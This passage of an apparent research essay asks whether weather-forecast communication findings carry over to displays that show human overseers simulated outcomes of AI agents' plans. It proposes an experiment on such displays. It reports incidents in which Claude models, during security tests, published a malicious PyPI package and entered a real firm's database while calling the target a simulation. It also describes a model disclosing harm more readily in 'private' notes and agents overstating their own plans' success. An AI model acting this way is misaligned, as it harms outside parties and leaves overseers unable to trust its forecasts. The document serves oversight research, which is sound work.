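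## Does the weather evidence carry over to AI plans?

Nobody seems to have tested overseers with a set of simulated outcomes of an AI agent's plan, so any advice drawn from weather research depends on the two cases being alike. Stephens, Edwards and Demeritt (2012) made a similar comparison in *Communicating probabilistic information from climate model ensembles*, which drew lessons from weather forecasting for people who communicate climate projections. They thought only some of the difficulties were unique to climate ensembles.

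Each finding from weather research also needs to be judged separately before it is applied to AI plans. Applying the findings to climate is much easier, because climate and weather models share a good deal of physics, but climate projections resemble AI plans in two ways. They depend partly on what people decide to do about emissions, and nobody can check a projection for 2080 for decades.

The argument for applying the weather evidence to AI plans needs six premises:

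1. Someone can describe a plan's effects as a set of simulated futures.
2. The spread of those futures shows roughly how wrong the forecast may be.
3. The misreadings come from displays and human minds in general, rather than from something peculiar to weather.
4. Whoever makes the forecast gains nothing from the reader's choice.
5. Nobody picked the forecast on the screen because it looked good.
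6. People check the forecasts against what happens.

All the premises except the one about misreadings concern the forecast rather than its reader. These five matter because an overseer can read a display perfectly and still approve a terrible plan if the forecast is bad.

### Can anyone simulate a plan?

A weather model calculates wind, rain and pressure everywhere, whether or not anyone asks for them, but a simulation of an AI plan covers only what its makers thought to include. In the hospital example, suppose the nurses on one ward print Monday's appointments from the old database at 6 a.m. If the makers didn't include this printout in the simulation, none of the 50 runs can show it failing.

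AI simulators are also still unreliable on what they do cover. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions. On command-line tasks, its predictions matched the real response 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before the training. If errors at different steps were independent, the model would predict every step of a ten-step plan correctly about 9% of the time. Errors probably cluster, which would raise that figure. An agent can also change course after an unexpected response, but by then the overseer has approved the whole plan.

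Other people's actions make prediction harder still. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested language models on records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders that take effect at the same time. The best model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but 20.8% when given only one player's. In the phases where armies move and fight, its score fell from 30.8% to 1.8%, about what it would have scored by assuming that the other players would do nothing.

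This test is strict, because one misplaced army makes the whole board wrong. But the models also overestimated how often plans would succeed, and errors in that direction are worrying. A hurricane's path doesn't depend on whether a town evacuates, but the outcomes of many workplace plans depend on how colleagues, customers and suppliers react.

A simulation can help without covering everything. Weather forecasts don't cover everything either, and a port still has to work out for itself what a gust will do to its cranes. The head of IT can name the outcomes that matter most, such as lost records or a booking system that is down at 8 a.m., and engineers can rehearse the move on a copy of the database. This gives AI oversight an advantage over weather forecasting, since forecasters can't make a test copy of the atmosphere. The premise is reasonable for plans that stay inside a system engineers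 can copy, but it gets weaker as more of the outcome depends on people.

### When all the simulations share a mistake

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

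In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a firm's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

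If Mythos 5 had shown an overseer 50 simulated outcomes of its plan, all 50 would probably have been based on the assumption that there were no real victims, and their agreement would have made the plan look safe. Giving the overseer a percentage would not have helped much. In one exchange, researchers replayed the incident up to an early point and asked the model how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when they asked why it was going ahead anyway.

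Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident without the surrounding history, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, about 1% of the model's steps clearly stated that the system was real. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the model in the incident had to raise the question unprompted. But the gap is very large, which suggests that the history leading up to each step distorted how the model interpreted the output. Simulations that started from the same history would probably have been distorted too.

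It is less clear that Mythos 5 simply made an honest mistake. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks to a belief that the targets were part of the exercise, but the company later became more doubtful. When researchers strengthened the signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about as often, in roughly 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route. The stated belief may therefore have been partly a rationalisation, but an overseer would have seen the same reassuring forecast either way.

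Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. A set of simulated outcomes wouldn't have exposed that mistake, because it was about permission.

Weather services reduce shared error by mixing different models, but this seems to help less with language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although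 at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers miss the same thing. If the checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

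If two checkers each miss 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will miss the same claim 1% of the time. In one of the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With those correlations, both checkers would miss 4.2% of false claims in a same-family pair and 3.3% in a mixed pair. Mixing families should therefore help by about one percentage point, but in practice it didn't reliably help. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, both models accepted slightly fewer false claims in mixed pairs than in same-family pairs (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method, they accepted slightly more (8.9% against 8.4%).

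How often models make the same errors depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that every model failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, while each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models that attempted it. All these studies used questions with known answers, and models might share more or fewer errors when they predict what a plan will do.

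Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If two models both label "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, both have made a mistake. But if both label only the false statement as true, the check misses the error. An overseer's software could similarly check whether models predict both that a plan will leave the records intact and that it will damage them, but it would also miss consistent errors.

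The best defence of the premise is that the people running the simulations can vary whichever assumption is most likely to be wrong. Some of the 50 runs could assume that the internet is real, or that the hospital's backup doesn't work. Another defence is a check from outside the simulation, like the aircraft that flew into Hurricane Otis. Without either, the spread shows only how much the results change with the things somebody chose to vary.

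### Misreadings with and without a map

Much of the weather evidence comes from maps, and few AI plans have a map. This difference matters most for the finding that people tend to see the widening forecast cone as a growing storm. Width on a map normally means distance on the ground, so a widening shape looks like an object getting bigger. A chart of cost against time doesn't show a physical object that could appear to grow.

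The mechanism behind the mistake may still apply to other charts. Padilla and colleagues ran hurricane displays through a computer model of visual attention. The features most likely to catch the eye were the border and centre line in the cone, and the spread of the tracks in the ensemble display. If people base their interpretation on whatever stands out, they will do so with any chart, but the mistake will depend on what stands out and what they think it means.

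Evidence from displays other than maps supports this broader claim. The people who mistook a temperature range for the day's rise and fall had been shown a bracket. Padilla and colleagues also cite work by Correll and Heer in which line charts with boundaries led to more biased decisions than scatter plots of the same data. Expertise doesn't seem to be enough to prevent such errors, since published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine have misread the confidence intervals their own fields use.

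The COVID-19 charts are weaker evidence. In a second experiment, Padilla and colleagues found that a chart with six models' forecasts raised Californians' ratings of their risk by about 0.4 of a point on a seven-point scale, compared with about 0.2 for other charts of the same deaths. This shows that the choice of display affects people's judgements even when the display isn't a map, but it can't show that anyone misread a chart, because the risk ratings had no right answer.

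The containment and collocation effects fall somewhere in between. The main experiments on both used hurricanes, and similar effects are plausible but untested in displays of AI plans. With containment, if the hospital's screen shows a range from 2 a.m. to 11 a.m., the head of IT may assume that the move can't finish at noon. With collocation, a single line that ends at exactly 8 a.m. on a chart of 50 runs may attract more attention than it deserves.

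Overseers may make similar mistakes even though, unlike students looking at an unfamiliar map, they are trained staff who know the system. The forecasters who leaned on a favourite run were also trained staff, and people already misjudge how reliable an AI system's answers are. This premise has the best support of the six if it is limited to the kinds of mistakes people will make, since the evidence gives no reason to expect mistakes of the same size.

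### A forecaster with something to gain

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor choosing between the town park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. She will book the hall if the chance of rain is high enough. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. The mayor can remove this incentive with a payment that depends on the forecast and the weather and exactly offsets what the forecaster gains from the booking. But to calculate the payment, she has to know what the booking is worth to him.

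Real weather forecasters also have interests, such as avoiding blame, but they rarely propose the plans their forecasts are used to judge. An AI agent may both propose a plan and forecast its consequences. If its training rewarded it for getting plans approved, it would stand to gain from a favorable forecast, like the hall owner's relative, and that gain would be hard to value.

A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy can still have a reason to mislead. Hudson (2024) explains this in *Joint Scoring Rules* with an example from Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to plans. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of finishing on time and plan B has a 25% chance. The overseer always chooses the plan with the better forecast. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a score closer to zero is better.

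If the forecaster is honest, the overseer chooses plan A and the expected score is

$$0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$$

If it falsely gives plan A a 20% chance, the overseer chooses plan B, and the expected score is

$$0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.75\ln 0.75 \approx -0.56$$

The lie improves the forecaster's score because plan B's failure is easier to predict, and the false forecast about plan A is never scored because plan A never runs. Othman and Sandholm proved that every scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike has this problem when there is one forecaster and the reader always takes the option that looks best.

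There is some evidence that an agent's forecasts of its own actions are too hopeful even when it has nobody to persuade. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) had three language models choose among four actions in a text-based household game. Before choosing, each model wrote down what it expected every action to lead to. In one case, the agent was already standing at a garbage can containing a CD it needed. It predicted that going to the can would let it arrive there and find the CD, although the game would have responded "Nothing happens." The agent then preferred this useless move to picking up the CD.

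Over 1,590 decisions, the models' own simulations changed their accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, while showing them the true results raised it by 8 to 11 points. The smallest model described 86% of failed actions as successful.

The simulations did help over whole games, raising one model's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, even though about two thirds of the objects it imagined finding weren't there. Just reminding the model of what it had seen earlier produced two thirds of that gain, so the simulations seem to have worked mainly by restating what it already knew. An agent's simulations could therefore improve its own performance and still give an overseer a poor idea of what will happen.

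What an AI system admits may also depend on who it expects to read the answer. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might be doing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. Anthropic doesn't consider this effect large, but it could matter for a consequence display, which is written for overseers to read.

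The obvious remedy is to get the forecast from a different system. In the household game, simulations by a larger model raised the smallest model's accuracy by 5 points, though this may have been because the larger model was better, not because it was separate. Hudson proves that competition can also remove the incentive to steer the overseer. If two forecasters predict the effects of every plan and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, neither gains from steering the overseer toward a more predictable plan, because that helps its rival just as much. Hudson's main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments used a toy environment. Even under fair competition, two models with the same blind spot could both be wrong.

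### The plan that looks best

An AI agent may consider many plans and show the overseer only the one with the best forecast. This selection makes the forecast misleading even if nobody is dishonest. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose an agent compares 20 plans that would each really cost 100. It predicts each cost separately, with bell-shaped errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10. Some predictions will be too high and others too low, and the agent recommends the plan with the lowest. The lowest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations below zero, so the overseer sees a cost of about

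$$100 - 1.87 \times 10 \approx 81$$

The screen might also give a range of 10 either side of the prediction, which for any one plan chosen in advance would contain the true cost 68% of the time. For the recommended plan, the range includes 100 only if none of the 20 predictions came out more than 10 too low. Each prediction has an 84.1% chance of avoiding that, so the chance for all 20 is

$$0.841^{20} \approx 3\%$$

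A 95% range does better but would still contain the truth only about 60% of the time. All 20 forecasts were calibrated, but the one the overseer saw was not, because it was picked for being the lowest.

When the plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the overseer picks. But the overseer can go wrong by comparing the plan that looks best with an option outside that group, such as doing nothing. If doing nothing would cost 90, the overseer will approve a plan that appears to cost 81 but actually costs 100.

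The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. With three equally good options, the estimate for the one that looks best is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If each option is truly one standard deviation better than the next, this falls to 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. With gaps of two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction, published after they found that a simulation error had made most of the original figures too small.

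The standard correction pulls each forecast towards the average for plans of its kind:

$$\text{corrected cost} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - \mu)$$

Here x is the predicted cost, μ is the average true cost of such plans, τ is the standard deviation of their true costs, and σ is the standard deviation of the prediction errors. In the example the true costs don't vary, so τ is zero and the corrected cost is 100. If they varied by as much as the errors, the correction would move each prediction halfway to the average. The correction requires knowing how much the true costs of such plans vary, but not how many plans the agent considered.

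Running fresh simulations of the winning plan is simpler, but it removes only the errors due to chance in the first set. If the plan looked better than it is because the simulator leaves out one of its drawbacks, the new simulations will leave it out too.

A better approach is the National Hurricane Center's, which sizes its cone from the errors of its past forecasts. A company could do the same by comparing the predicted and actual costs of plans it has approved. The agent chose those plans for their good forecasts too, so the errors would include the effect of the optimizer's curse, along with any errors that all the simulations shared. This would require many similar plans and an agent that hadn't changed much since it made them.

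Unlike people who post only the most alarming model run, the weather service avoids the curse because it publishes an official forecast for every day, whatever the forecast shows.

### Plans that never run

A weather service can check all its rain forecasts because people's decisions don't affect whether it rains. But when an overseer rejects an AI plan, nobody finds out what the plan would have done, so nobody can check the forecast of its consequences.

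Suppose a hospital's head of IT rejects every plan with a stated chance of failure above 10%. After a few years the hospital may know whether plans with a 5% forecast fail about 5% of the time, but it will have no evidence about plans with a 30% forecast. If those plans would also fail only 5% of the time, the hospital will keep rejecting good plans without learning of its mistake. If the forecasts make dangerous plans look safe, it will find out only when approved plans fail.

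Forecasters need dozens of outcomes to notice even a sizeable error in their probabilities, and an overseer who sees outcomes only for approved plans will collect them more slowly. Those outcomes are also an unrepresentative sample, since the approved plans are the ones that looked safest.

One way to fill the gap is to approve a few plans at random. Hudson cites a result by Chen and colleagues showing that a decision maker can get honest forecasts for every option by giving each one some chance of being chosen. An overseer could do this with minor, reversible changes, such as a new layout for an internal report. An overseer should not do it with plans that might destroy patient records, even though the forecasts for those plans most need checking.

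With software, engineers can also sometimes return a system to an earlier state and try something else. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), Canale and Soulis did this with agents that handled refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. They took 62 runs in which an agent had failed, restored each one to the moment before a chosen step, replaced that action and let the agent continue. They tested each replacement five times, and also replayed the original action five times because an agent might succeed on a second attempt anyway. The replacements proposed by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points more than repeating the original action did.

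The researchers could measure what a different action would have achieved because the shop was a deterministic program. Before each replay, they checked that it reproduced every earlier response exactly. Nobody can restore a hospital to Sunday night with the same staff and patients. Ni and colleagues could check predictions about moves that nobody made in Diplomacy, because the game's rules determine what any set of orders would have done. They also studied a betting market, where they had no way to check such predictions. Most plans that involve other people are closer to the market in this respect.

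Learning from replays may not make someone a better overseer. One of the best models at diagnosing the shop's failures afterwards was the worst of five at stepping in during live runs. Human overseers may be different, but the result is a reason to test their decisions on live cases as well as old ones.

### Sorting the lessons

Lessons about how people misread displays depend mainly on the premise about minds and displays, which has the best support. Lessons about acting on a forecast also require a sound forecast, so most of them apply to AI plans only under conditions that weather services usually meet but an AI system may not.

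| Lesson from weather | Does it carry over? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Some readers take a range or percentage for a definite amount | Yes | People made this mistake with temperatures and rain, without a map |
| Readers may take a drawn edge for the limit of what can happen | Probably | The main tests used storms, but people also misread intervals on ordinary charts |
| Liking or trusting a display doesn't show that people understand it | Yes | Studies of AI oversight point the same way |
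| A wide spread is a reason for caution, and a narrow one for confidence | The first part does | Confidence is justified only if the runs vary the assumptions most likely to be wrong |
| Percentages help people weigh a risk against the cost of avoiding it | On conditions | Similar plans must have failed about as often as forecast, and the simulation must include the harm |
| Individual outcomes show the order of events and the rare cases | On conditions | Someone other than the planning agent should produce or check them |
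| A range shows how far the outcome may be from the forecast | On conditions | For a recommended plan, the range must allow for the optimizer's curse |
| A widening shape looks like a growing storm | No | The mistake depends on a map |
| About 33 tracks are better than 9 or 65 | No | The numbers come from one design of hurricane map |
| The forecaster has little to gain from the reader's decision | No | The agent that wants approval may also write the forecast |
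| Experience soon shows how good the forecasts are | No | Rejected plans have no outcomes, and approved ones are a biased sample |

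## Designing and testing a consequence display

The invented hospital from earlier sections can serve as a test case, this time with more runs and worse outcomes. Its figures are also invented. An AI agent proposes to migrate the hospital's appointment system and has simulated the migration 200 times. The booking system is down for one to six hours in 190 runs and for a day in 8 runs. In the other 2 runs, the hospital permanently loses appointment records. The head of IT has to approve or reject the plan.

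Suppose ordinary downtime costs the hospital $10,000, a day's outage $200,000 and permanent data loss $5 million. The expected cost of the migration in dollars is

$$0.95 \times 10{,}000 + 0.04 \times 200{,}000 + 0.01 \times 5{,}000{,}000 = 67{,}500$$

The two data-loss runs account for $50,000 of this, or about three quarters. If the new system is worth $100,000 to the hospital, the plan is worth approving, but a display without those two runs would leave out most of the cost the head of IT has to weigh.

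### What two runs in 200 can show

A harm with a 1% chance is easy to miss. The chance that 20 independent runs all avoid it is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$$

It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm with a 1% rate at least once. With 200 runs there is a 13% chance of missing it, so the agent could quite easily have reported no data loss. Finding none would have been weak reassurance, because zero cases in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

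With only two cases in 200 runs, the true rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 3.6%. Across that range, the expected cost of the migration goes from about $23,000 to about $197,000. The plan is worthwhile only if the chance of data loss is below about 1.7%, so the head of IT can't be sure from these runs that approving it is right. If the agent chose this plan from many because its forecast looked good, the optimizer's curse means the true risk is probably higher than the forecast.

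About 1,500 runs would narrow a 1% estimate to within half a percentage point. Fewer runs may be enough. If the hospital loses records only when the backup fails, engineers can simulate 100 migrations in which the backup has failed. If half of those end in data loss, and backups fail 2% of the time, the overall chance is 1%. This estimate depends heavily on the 2% figure, which has to come from data on real backups.

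Running more simulations doesn't remove errors that they all share. Zhu and Cai point out that one completed real run by an agent can show that a task is feasible but is poor evidence about rare failures.

### Five displays of the same runs

| Display | What the head of IT sees | Bad runs included |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | "Expected downtime: 3 hours" | None |
| 90% range | "Downtime: 1 to 6 hours" | None |
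| Sampled runs | 20 timelines, picked at random from the 200 | One on average, and none about a third of the time |
| Named harms | "Outage of a day: 4%. Permanent loss of records: 1%." | All ten |
| Combination | The number of runs with each harm, a chart of all 200 runs, one data-loss run step by step, and the assumptions behind every run | All ten |

Nobody appears to have tested these displays on overseers. The misreadings predicted here are inferences, mostly from weather research.

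**Best estimate.** Given a figure of "3 hours", the head of IT would probably allow for a bad night of five or six hours, but not for lost records. The two numbers in the Grand Forks flood forecast had a similar effect.

**The 90% range** leaves out the ten longest and ten shortest outcomes, so every bad run falls above its upper end. The containment effect suggests that the head of IT would treat six hours as the worst that could happen. Zou and colleagues asked people which of two values was a realistic upper limit for a set of climate forecasts. Those who saw a shaded band were much more likely to choose the lower value than those who saw separate lines.

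The type of chart also affects how well people judge extreme outcomes. Mulder, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding representations of uncertainty, an eye-tracking study*, showed 65 students forecasts of ice thickness. The students largely judged extreme values correctly from shaded bands and spaghetti plots but misjudged them from box plots. They spent only about 8% of their time on the box plot's key. In an earlier survey with the same charts, non-experts had put the maximum below the top of the box plot's whisker, although the key explained that a tenth of the outcomes lay above the whisker. Even someone who read the key to the hospital's range carefully could not tell that the outcomes beyond six hours included lost records.

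**Sampled runs.** A random sample of 20 timelines would miss both data-loss runs about four times in five. Mulder and colleagues found that people took the highest line on a spaghetti plot as the maximum, so the head of IT would probably take the worst timeline shown as the worst case. If one data-loss run did appear, the head of IT would probably overestimate the risk. That run would make up 5% of the lines, five times the share of data-loss runs in the full set, and it would be hard to ignore. In *Anchoring Bias and Ensembles* (2024), a Utah forecaster admits to looking immediately at the snowiest member of an 82-member ensemble. The collocation effect could add to the problem if a timeline ended just as the clinics opened. The same plan might therefore pass or fail depending on which runs the software picked.

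**Named harms.** Percentages are the easiest to use with the cost-loss rule, but the head of IT might round 1% down to "won't happen". In the road-salting experiments, students seem to have discounted much larger risks on the very cold night. Some overseers might also take "permanent loss of records: 1%" to mean that the hospital will lose 1% of its records. "In 2 of 200 simulations, the hospital permanently lost records" is harder to misread that way.

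An overseer might also overestimate the 1% chance of data loss because the outcome is frightening. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports that an event's severity affected how likely Southeast Asian weather forecasters thought it was, apparently without their noticing. It is unclear which mistake would be more common among overseers.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research by Hohle and Teigen finding that the wording of a one-sided limit affects what people focus on. Phrases like "more than a 10% chance" drew people's attention to the event happening, while "less than" drew it to the event not happening. "Less than 4%" and "more than 0.1%" both fit the hospital's data-loss rate, but they would probably leave different impressions, so giving both ends of the range is fairer.

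**Combination.** The likely failure is that people don't read all of it. When a chart of ice thickness had a line through the middle, the students' eyes stayed near that line even when they had to estimate the maximum, so the hospital's display should put the harms first and the typical downtime after them. The data journalists in Garro and colleagues' workshop preferred layers, with a simple main message and more detail for those who want it. Layers would suit an overseer too, as long as data loss is visible without opening one.

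A fuller display, like the one in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. The combination still looks like the best of the five designs, because it is the only one that shows how often each harm occurred, how it came about and the assumptions behind the simulations, though overseers might not use all that information.

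### Showing a reasonable worst case

A display could also lead with one bad outcome for the overseer to prepare for, as the US National Hurricane Center does for storm surge. Its *Potential Storm Surge Flooding Map* (2016) combines hundreds of simulated surges from storms with different tracks, speeds and strengths. For each place, it shows the height that the water has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The Center calls this a reasonable worst case and recommends preparing for it. UCAR, which trains forecasters, teaches that it is not an absolute worst case.

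Copying the 1-in-10 level would not work for the hospital. The twentieth-worst of the 200 runs is an ordinary outage of six hours or less, so this "worst case" would leave out all ten bad runs. The level makes more sense for floods, because water depth varies continuously and a slightly rarer flood is usually only somewhat deeper. The hospital's outcomes jump from outages of a few hours to a day-long outage, and then to permanent data loss. The hospital's display would need a much rarer level, such as 1 in 200, to include the data loss.

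A worst case that looks mild can also do harm. Eastern Research Group's *Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program Socio-Economic Research and Recommendations* (2013) found that forecasts of deep water made people more likely to evacuate, but forecasts of shallower water might discourage them from leaving even when the flood could kill them. In early tests of the maps, some people thought the label "very low" could mean little to worry about. A head of IT who read "reasonable worst case: 6 hours" might feel safer than one who had seen no worst case.

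Another difficulty is that the surge map's 10% applies to "any individual location", much as the forecast cone's two thirds applies to each circle and not to the whole path. If surges in ten coastal towns were independent, the chance that at least one would exceed its mapped height would be 65%. Surges in neighbouring towns tend to rise together, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 10%.

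Combining separate worst cases can also show an impossible outcome. For long-term planning, the National Hurricane Center's *National Storm Surge Risk Maps* combine many hypothetical storms to show a near-worst flood for each place. JLC's *New Online "Slosh" Maps Show Worst-Case Hurricane Surge Risk* quotes a Weather Service meteorologist as saying of the Louisiana map, "That map can never happen (in total)." A hospital screen that listed the worst outcome for each clinic would have the same fault. Showing one complete run would be better, because all its events happened together.

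The biggest difference from storm surge is that an overseer can prevent the outcome by rejecting the plan. Exaggerating a hurricane's worst case leads a coastal town, at most, to make unnecessary preparations, but a head of IT who sees lost records on the screen may reject a plan that was worth approving. With the figures above, that mistake would cost the hospital $32,500 on average.

Always showing the single worst run would make this more common. Suppose a plan has a 0.1% chance of data loss, which is low enough to accept. The chance of seeing data loss in at least one run would be 18% after 200 runs and 63% after 1,000. A safe plan would therefore look more dangerous as engineers tested it more thoroughly. Showing the outcome at a fixed probability level, such as 1 in 200, avoids this, as does printing the number of runs beside the scenario.

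The screen should also forecast what happens if the overseer rejects the plan. The old system might lose the records too, and showing only an alarming forecast for the migration would make keeping the old system look risk-free. Offering more than two choices would also help. If both data-loss runs began with a failed backup, the head of IT could approve the migration on condition that someone tests the backup first. The worst case could then lead to a precaution, as it does on the coast, rather than only to a refusal.

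The Center's guide for emergency managers also lists what the surge map leaves out, such as freshwater flooding from rain. A consequence display needs a similar list, which for the hospital might include any printouts or reports that depend on the old database and aren't in the simulation.

### Judging displays by decisions

People's ratings of a display are poor evidence that it works. In the 2013 research by Eastern Research Group, members of the public rated two redrawn forecast cones as useful and easy to understand, but tended to assume wrongly that the storm would stay inside them. Researchers still collect such ratings. *Striking a Balance* (2024), a study of charts with several forecasts, measured trust, surprise and effort as well as performance.

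The most relevant standard for oversight is how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is how *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight. The paper describes measuring this as an open problem and adds that it is also hard to test whether an oversight arrangement meets legal requirements.

A method from research on charts could help test a consequence display. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares real readers with two imaginary ones who always make the best decision they can. One sees only the general odds, and the other also sees the display. The difference between their average scores is the most that the display could be worth.

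In their weather example, people decide whether to salt a car park. They lose 100 points if it freezes and they haven't salted, and 10 if they salt unnecessarily. The chance of freezing is about 1%, 5%, 11% or 16%, each equally often. Someone who knows only the overall odds does best by never salting, and loses 8.0 points on average. Someone who reads the forecast perfectly salts at 11% and 16%, and loses 5.7 on average. Even a perfect display could therefore save only 2.3 points, so if an experiment found little difference between displays, the reason might be only that there was little to gain.

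A test like this works only if participants know everything they need to make a good decision. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) therefore gave participants explicit payoffs and a decision threshold, and checked that they understood the problem before they began. *Evaluating Bayesian Model Visualisations* (2022) also recommends telling participants how good their decisions were and letting them spread their bets across options when a single choice is hard.

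### An experiment with overseers

The experiment proposed here would compare the five displays with a text-only control. The control group would get the same facts as the combination group, but only in sentences. This comparison matters because plain sentences have worked as well as pictures in some weather experiments.

Participants should be people who approve changes to computer systems at work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to check Python programs written by an AI agent. Beginners found and fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Results from students might therefore not apply to a hospital's head of IT.

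#### The plans

Each person would judge 64 plans, 16 a week for four weeks. Sixty would have a complete forecast, and six of those would be harmful. A realistic share of harmful plans would be lower, but the experiment would then need far more decisions. In the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, a much larger share of the actions was problematic, so participants had more reason than usual to be suspicious.

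Every harmful plan would have a harmless twin in a different week. The two would differ in only one fact, such as whether the backup was on a separate machine. *SEAM* (2026) used this method to test AI agents that operate computers. When asked for a judgement, agents that reasoned before answering said "stop" to 90–97% of harmful tasks but only 9–15% of harmless twins, so they weren't simply refusing everything. Many agents still went ahead with tasks that they recognised as harmful when asked, which is a good reason to score what overseers approve as well as what they say about a plan.

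The harmless twin would have the same ten bad runs as the original example, with eight long outages and two cases of data loss. In the harmful twin, all ten would end in data loss. Approving the harmful plan would cost the hospital $159,500 on average, about five times as much as rejecting the harmless one.

The other four plans, one a week, would each contain a danger missing from the simulation. For example, a plan's description might mention the nurses' 6 a.m. printout from the old database, which no run includes. A good display could make people trust the forecast so much that they stop reading the plan, and these four plans would reveal whether that happens. Without them, there would be little reason to involve people in the experiment, since a simple program could apply the cost-loss rule perfectly to the other 60 plans. People might add something by noticing the dangers the simulation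 misses, which could lead to what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, when a person and an AI system together do better than either alone.

#### The score

Researchers would score each choice by its expected loss, so that a bad decision wouldn't score well because of a lucky outcome. They would also deduct a small amount from participants' pay for every dollar of expected loss, to avoid the incentive to gamble that the road-salting game created.

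The method of Wu and colleagues shows how much each display could achieve on the 60 plans with complete forecasts.

| Display | Best possible average gain per plan |
|---|---|
| Best estimate or 90% range | $13,000 |
| 20 sampled runs | $21,000 |
| Named harms, combination or text only | $29,000 |

The best estimate and the range are the same for both twins, so even someone who read them perfectly could do no better than approve every plan. A poor score with either display would show that it lacked information, not that people misread it. If people who saw the named harms gained only $21,000 a plan, they would be using about half of the available information, and the shortfall would come from how they read the numbers or acted on them.

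#### Tests for particular misreadings

To test for the containment effect, researchers could vary when the clinics open. In some plans, the clinics would open ten minutes before the end of the six-hour range, and in others ten minutes after it. The chance of a late finish would be nearly the same in both. If approvals were much higher for the later opening among people who saw the range, but not among those who saw only text, the edge of the range would be the likely cause.

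The collocation test would follow Padilla's matched hurricane maps. In one version of a plan, a sampled timeline would end exactly when the clinics opened, and in the other it would end 20 minutes earlier. Both versions would have the same number of late runs, so any consistent difference in approvals would come from where that timeline ended.

To catch deterministic construal errors, researchers should ask participants what they think the display shows before giving them any instructions or comprehension checks.

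#### Four weeks instead of one hour

A single session can't show whether people learn or stop paying attention. *Communicating Uncertainty and Risk in Air Quality Maps* (2020) cites experiments in which people used uncertain forecasts to decide when to leave for a bus. They tended to make better decisions over time, perhaps because they saw straight away when the bus came.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar improvement. Their participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had done. Practice could explain some of this. The effect of an obvious failure may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a program had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. These counts are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the result is a reason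 to vary the order of plans.

The hospital experiment should also vary the feedback. Half the participants would learn what happened only after plans they approved, as real overseers do. The other half would learn the outcome of every plan, which is possible in a simulation. Comparing the two groups would show how much overseers lose by never learning how the plans they reject would have turned out. Even with full feedback, participants might never see a rare harm. Someone who approved all 54 harmless plans would have a 58% chance of never seeing data loss.

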